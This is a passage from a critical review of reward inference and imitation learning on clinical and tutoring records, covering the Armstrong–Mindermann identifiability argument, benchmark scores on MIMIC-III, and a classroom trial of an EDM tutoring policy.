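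**Mistaken beliefs.** Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics to 80% of patients with a cold, which implies an action-value difference of 1.39 between prescribing and not prescribing. She believes that antibiotics raise the chance of being well the next day by 30 percentage points, and she values being well at 5.13 more than being ill. With β = 0.9, her belief and this value explain the whole difference (0.9 × 0.3 × 5.13 = 1.39). Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds, so a learner with accurate dynamics will instead attribute the 1.39 to her liking to prescribe. Wei and colleagues' joint method can represent a doctor like this, given a prior on how accurate her beliefs are.

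These complications can produce identical records. If clinicians split evenly between two treatments, they may be indifferent, belong to two groups that prefer different treatments, be responding to something that isn't on the chart, or not know which treatment is better.

### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to work out what an irrational agent wants. They model a person as a reward R and a *planner* P, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. A fully rational planner always picks the best action, a soft-optimal one usually does, and a human one has biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = P(R).

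Now define an opposite planner, P⁻, which treats each reward as if its sign were reversed, so that P⁻(R) = P(−R). Then

P⁻(−R) = P(R) = π

Clinicians who treat their patients well because they want them to recover therefore behave exactly like clinicians who want their patients to die but always do the opposite of what would kill them. The same behaviour also fits clinicians who have no aims and follow π out of habit, which corresponds to a planner that ignores the reward.

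Observing the same clinicians under different dynamics can reveal which shaped reward is theirs, but it can't distinguish these two kinds of clinician. The equation above holds under any dynamics, so they would make the same choices in every hospital. Confusing them could also be very harmful, since a policy that maximised −R would be the worst possible policy under R.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and by that measure the strange explanations aren't much more complicated. A program only needs to flip two signs to turn the original pair into the opposite one. The habit explanation is also short, because any program that specifies a planner and a reward can be run to produce the policy. Describing the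 policy alone therefore takes at most slightly more code than describing the simplest pair. A realistic account of a person may well be longer, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are biases and which reflect what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs simple "normative" assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. One such assumption might be that people act more in line with their aims when they have time to think.

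One possible reply is that the argument would also apply to physics, where simplicity has been a good guide. A physicist could divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, some of which would also have short descriptions. Perhaps simplicity would work for people too. However, physicists can often test a proposed law by predicting the results of new experiments, whereas the opposite planner makes the same predictions as the original in every experiment. Occam's razor may be enough to predict what people will do but not to find out what they want, especially since the simplest description of their behaviour may not mention planners or rewards.

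Another reply is to measure complexity differently, for example by including the program's running time. This doesn't rule out the opposite planner, because flipping two signs takes almost no time. A more radical reply is that people don't have a single reward. There would then be no correct answer to find, but the analyst would still have to decide which reward best summarises someone's behaviour for a given purpose, which also requires an assumption.

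In practice, an analyst could ask people what they want. Their answers are also behaviour, so the analyst must assume that they are honest and know their own aims, but most analysts would accept this more readily than a theory of human error. Soft-optimal choice is also a normative assumption. It rules out the possibility that clinicians want their patients to die, which is probably uncontroversial, but it helps much less with ordinary errors. To decide whether the doctor who prescribes antibiotics for colds likes prescribing them or mistakenly believes they treat colds, an analyst has to know something about her beliefs.

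None of this affects imitation, because all the explanations lead to the same policy.

### Intensive-care records

Jarrett and colleagues tested EDM, which adds a model of the recorded states to behavioural cloning, on the MIMIC-III records. In the harder of their two tasks, clinicians decided each day whether to give antibiotics, ventilation, both or neither. The table gives each policy's action-matching scores on held-out patients.

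| Method | Actions matched | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EDM | 72.0% | 0.873 |
| ValueDICE | 70.7% | 0.864 |
| RCAL | 70.1% | 0.864 |
| Behavioural cloning | 69.6% | 0.859 |
| Deep successor features | 68.2% | 0.857 |
| Random choice | 25.1% | 0.500 |

EDM matched 24 more decisions per thousand than cloning. This gap would be about 2.6 standard errors if the two scores were independent, but that is a rough guide because both methods were trained and tested on the same set of patients. EDM's lead over ValueDICE is about 1.5 standard errors. In the simpler task of deciding only whether to ventilate, EDM matched 89.1% of decisions and ValueDICE 87.5%.

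Lee and colleagues also used MIMIC-III, but studied 17,898 patients with sepsis. The state contained 46 measurements, and the action was one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Their reward-learning method matched 79% of held-out decisions, and the regularised imitator it started from matched 80%, so learning a reward barely changed accuracy.

Two older reward-learning methods matched 39% and 36%, a plain classifier matched 29%, and random choice matched 20%. A more useful baseline than random choice would be always recommending the most common dose, which must match at least 20% and could match far more if most patients received no vasopressor. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell how much of the 80% reflects decisions that were easy to predict.

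Lee and colleagues also found that the reward was high for giving a vasopressor to patients with low blood pressure, few platelets or a fast heart rate, and low for withholding it. A practising intensivist confirmed that this made sense. But log π(a|s) from a cloned policy would show much the same pattern if clinicians usually treat such patients. The intensivist's approval therefore shows that the reward is consistent with normal practice, but doesn't establish that it captures the reasons for that practice. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is not guaranteed to be the true one.

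**None of these scores shows that a policy would treat patients better than the clinicians did.** A policy that matched every decision would do exactly as well as they did. A better policy would have to choose differently in some cases, and action matching counts every difference as an error, even one that would help the patient.

Islam's dissertation includes a case where the appeal of the learned policies is that they disagree with the clinicians. Clinicians began treating one patient, from another hospital dataset, 486 minutes after arrival. EDM recommended starting after 176 minutes, and Islam's most elaborate method, CCHAL, recommended starting after 65, about seven hours before the clinicians did. The patient's vital signs were already abnormal, so earlier treatment may have been a good idea. But the records can't show what it would have done for this patient, and a single case doesn't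 show how often the policy would recommend treatment for patients who never needed it. Islam reasonably describes the clinicians' actions as a high-quality reference rather than a perfect standard, but a policy's disagreements with them shouldn't count in its favour without other evidence.

### Methods for mixed and changing aims

Islam's dissertation brings together several methods that relax the assumption of one fixed reward. The earliest, EM-EDM, dates from 2024 and allows different people to have different aims. It sorts demonstrations into groups while learning a policy for each group:

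1. Make a provisional guess about which group each demonstration belongs to.
2. Train an EDM policy on each group.
3. Calculate how probable each policy makes each person's recorded choices, and update the groups accordingly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In the example with two kinds of students, suppose a student chose to work independently on seven of ten problems. These choices are 9^7/9^3 = 6,561 times as probable under the first group's policy as under the second's, so the method would place the student in the first group with near certainty. A fairly short record can therefore be enough to sort people whose habits differ this much.

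THEMES, published in 2025, also allows aims to change over time. It divides each demonstration into stretches in which the situation stays similar, then applies EM-EDM to the stretches. It also learns a reward that helps it revise the boundaries between stretches. A clinician could then belong to one group while monitoring a stable patient and another once the patient deteriorates.

Islam compared these methods on three sets of hospital records and one set from tutoring software, averaging results over ten random splits into training and test data. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a policy recommends the actions people took and does not recommend others.

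| Records | Cloning | EDM | EM-EDM | THEMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Mayo | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| CCHS | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Tutoring | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

THEMES has the highest score in every row, but only its gain on MIMIC-III is large compared with the variation between runs. Islam attributes its success there partly to the size of the dataset, which had about 6,400 training demonstrations from high-risk patients with good outcomes, compared with about 96 at CCHS. On the tutoring data, THEMES scores only 0.03 higher than ordinary EDM.

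The cloning scores are surprisingly low. On MIMIC-III, cloning had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, whereas the cloned policy of Jarrett and colleagues reached at least 0.86 on their tasks from the same database. The tasks and patients differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a competent clone should learn something from thousands of demonstrations, and EDM without its occupancy loss is itself a form of cloning. The comparison is therefore better evidence for grouping demonstrations than for EDM's advantage over cloning.

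Islam describes the groups as having different reward functions, but the scores only show that sorting people by how they behave makes their choices easier to predict. Two groups of clinicians with the same aims could behave differently because one has better equipment or more experience. A student who starts to work alone halfway through a session may have a new aim, or may have learned enough to manage without help. A researcher would need evidence beyond the choices themselves to show that the aims differ, and could get it by, for example, asking the students in advance whether they want to learn or to finish quickly.

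Two later methods use outcome data. HALIDE gives more weight to demonstrations by students who learned more, and Islam reports that adding weaker demonstrations without this ranking made the policy worse. CCHAL also learns from failures by comparing decisions in successful and unsuccessful cases. It scored higher than THEMES on three of the four datasets and about the same on MIMIC-III. These results suggest that knowing outcomes helps when demonstrators' skill is imperfect, but neither method can be used as designed in the strictly batch setting, where the data don't show who succeeded.

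### A classroom trial

Islam also tested an EDM policy on real students, which gives the most direct evidence here of what happens when such a policy starts making decisions. The trial used Pyrenees, a web-based tutor for probability, as homework for a university computer science course in spring 2026. For most of the twelve training problems, a student could solve the problem alone, study a worked example, or solve it together with the tutor. The trial had 104 students in three conditions:

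- **The EDM policy** (39 students). Students chose how to approach each problem, and the policy replaced their choice if it disagreed.
- **The reinforcement-learning policy** (39 students). This worked in the same way, but used a policy trained by conservative Q-learning to increase learning gains.
- **The baseline** (26 students). The tutor picked one of the three approaches at random. Islam calls this condition "Expert" because experts had designed all three approaches, but no expert chose between them.

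The main outcome was the *normalised learning gain*, the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved: (post-test − pre-test)/(1 − pre-test). A student who went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have a gain of 0.5. Islam also used scores on the post-test and on a second post-test with similar problems in unfamiliar settings, as well as two other versions of the gain. The *p*-values in the table come from one-sided tests, which check only whether the EDM policy did better.

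| Measure | EDM policy | Reinforcement learning | Baseline | *p*, against reinforcement learning | *p*, against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-test score (*p*-values adjusted for pre-test) | 0.908 | 0.842 | 0.846 | 0.048 | 0.017 |
| Learning gain | 0.685 | 0.485 | 0.331 | 0.111 | 0.016 |
| Second post-test score | 0.948 | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.067 | 0.056 |
| Learning gain, second post-test | 0.829 | 0.676 | 0.600 | 0.117 | 0.038 |
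| Learning gain, square-root version | 0.323 | 0.239 | 0.169 | 0.114 | 0.015 |

The EDM policy had the best average on all five measures. It beat the baseline significantly on four and the reinforcement-learning policy on one. These tests were one-sided. Two-sided tests would double the *p*-values, leaving three significant results against the baseline and none against reinforcement learning. Tests for any difference among the three conditions were not significant on any measure. The five measures also overlap heavily, so the four significant results against the baseline are not independent.

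Islam excluded students with perfect pre-test scores, who had no room to improve. This left 69 students, only 16 of them in the baseline. To make the groups similar in size, Islam added 11 baseline students, drawn at random from 35 who had received the same treatment in the previous year's course, so 11 of the 27 baseline students were not randomly assigned to their group. Islam found no significant differences between the two years in pre-test scores or time spent on the tutor, but with samples this small, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. A different draw of 11 students could also have changed the result, which using all 35 would have avoided.

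A few extreme scores also affect the result. One baseline student had a learning gain of −3, the same as someone who fell from 0.9 on the pre-test to 0.6 on the post-test. Removing this student would raise the baseline average from 0.33 to 0.46 and shrink the EDM policy's lead by more than a third. The variation would also shrink, so the one-sided *p*-value would rise only to about 0.04, which means the result doesn't depend entirely on this student.

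The EDM policy learned from 244 students over five semesters, and the reinforcement-learning policy from 2,716 students over 13. Islam presents this as evidence that imitation needs less data. But the 244 students had all made their own choices, some as recently as 2025, while the larger dataset ended in 2022 and could include decisions that the tutor had made. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of newer or more relevant data. Training both policies on the same 244 students would have compared the algorithms more fairly.

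The EDM policy wasn't strictly batch either, because it used test scores to weight the demonstrations. A student whose learning gain was one standard deviation above average counted about 20 times as much as one whose gain was one standard deviation below. Some of the policy's success may come from giving more weight to students who learned more.

The EDM policy replaced 28.2% of students' choices, compared with 66.7% for the reinforcement-learning policy. Islam interprets this as greater respect for students' autonomy, though one would also expect a policy trained to imitate students to replace fewer of their choices. The reinforcement-learning policy replaced all ten choices for 12 of its 39 students and never recommended working with the tutor.

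Extra practice at solving problems alone may have contributed more to the learning results than any adjustment to individual students. In the final decisions, students under the EDM policy solved 82.3% of problems alone, while those under the reinforcement-learning policy studied worked examples for 76.9%. The post-tests consisted of problems to solve alone. If the EDM policy always recommends its most probable action, it could favour independent work almost everywhere just because that was the most common choice in many situations. A rule that always told students to work alone would have replaced 38.5% of the choices in the EDM group, not many more than the policy did. Testing this rule as a fourth condition would have shown whether the policy's 130 measurements of each student added anything.

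Students under the EDM policy also spent 1.52 hours on the tutor, compared with 1.11 hours under the reinforcement-learning policy. Islam counts this as a benefit, since students could decide how long to stay engaged. But solving a problem probably takes longer than reading a solution, and the extra time could explain some of the extra learning. Time is less of a concern in the comparison with the baseline, under which students spent 1.44 hours.

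The trial also produced a real example of distribution shift. Students in the two groups had similar preferences at their first choice. Over the next nine choices, students under the EDM policy chose to work alone 63% of the time, compared with 42% under the reinforcement-learning policy. The policies seem to have changed what students wanted to do, or at least what they asked for. A test on held-out records couldn't have detected this, because the students in those records had never encountered either policy.

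Even if a larger trial confirmed the EDM policy's advantage, that would be evidence for imitation rather than reward inference. The policy chose between the three approaches without using an inferred reward, and the trial didn't test any claim about what students were trying to achieve. The trial also didn't include a policy trained by plain cloning on the same weighted demonstrations, so it can't show whether EDM's model of the recorded states contributed to the result.
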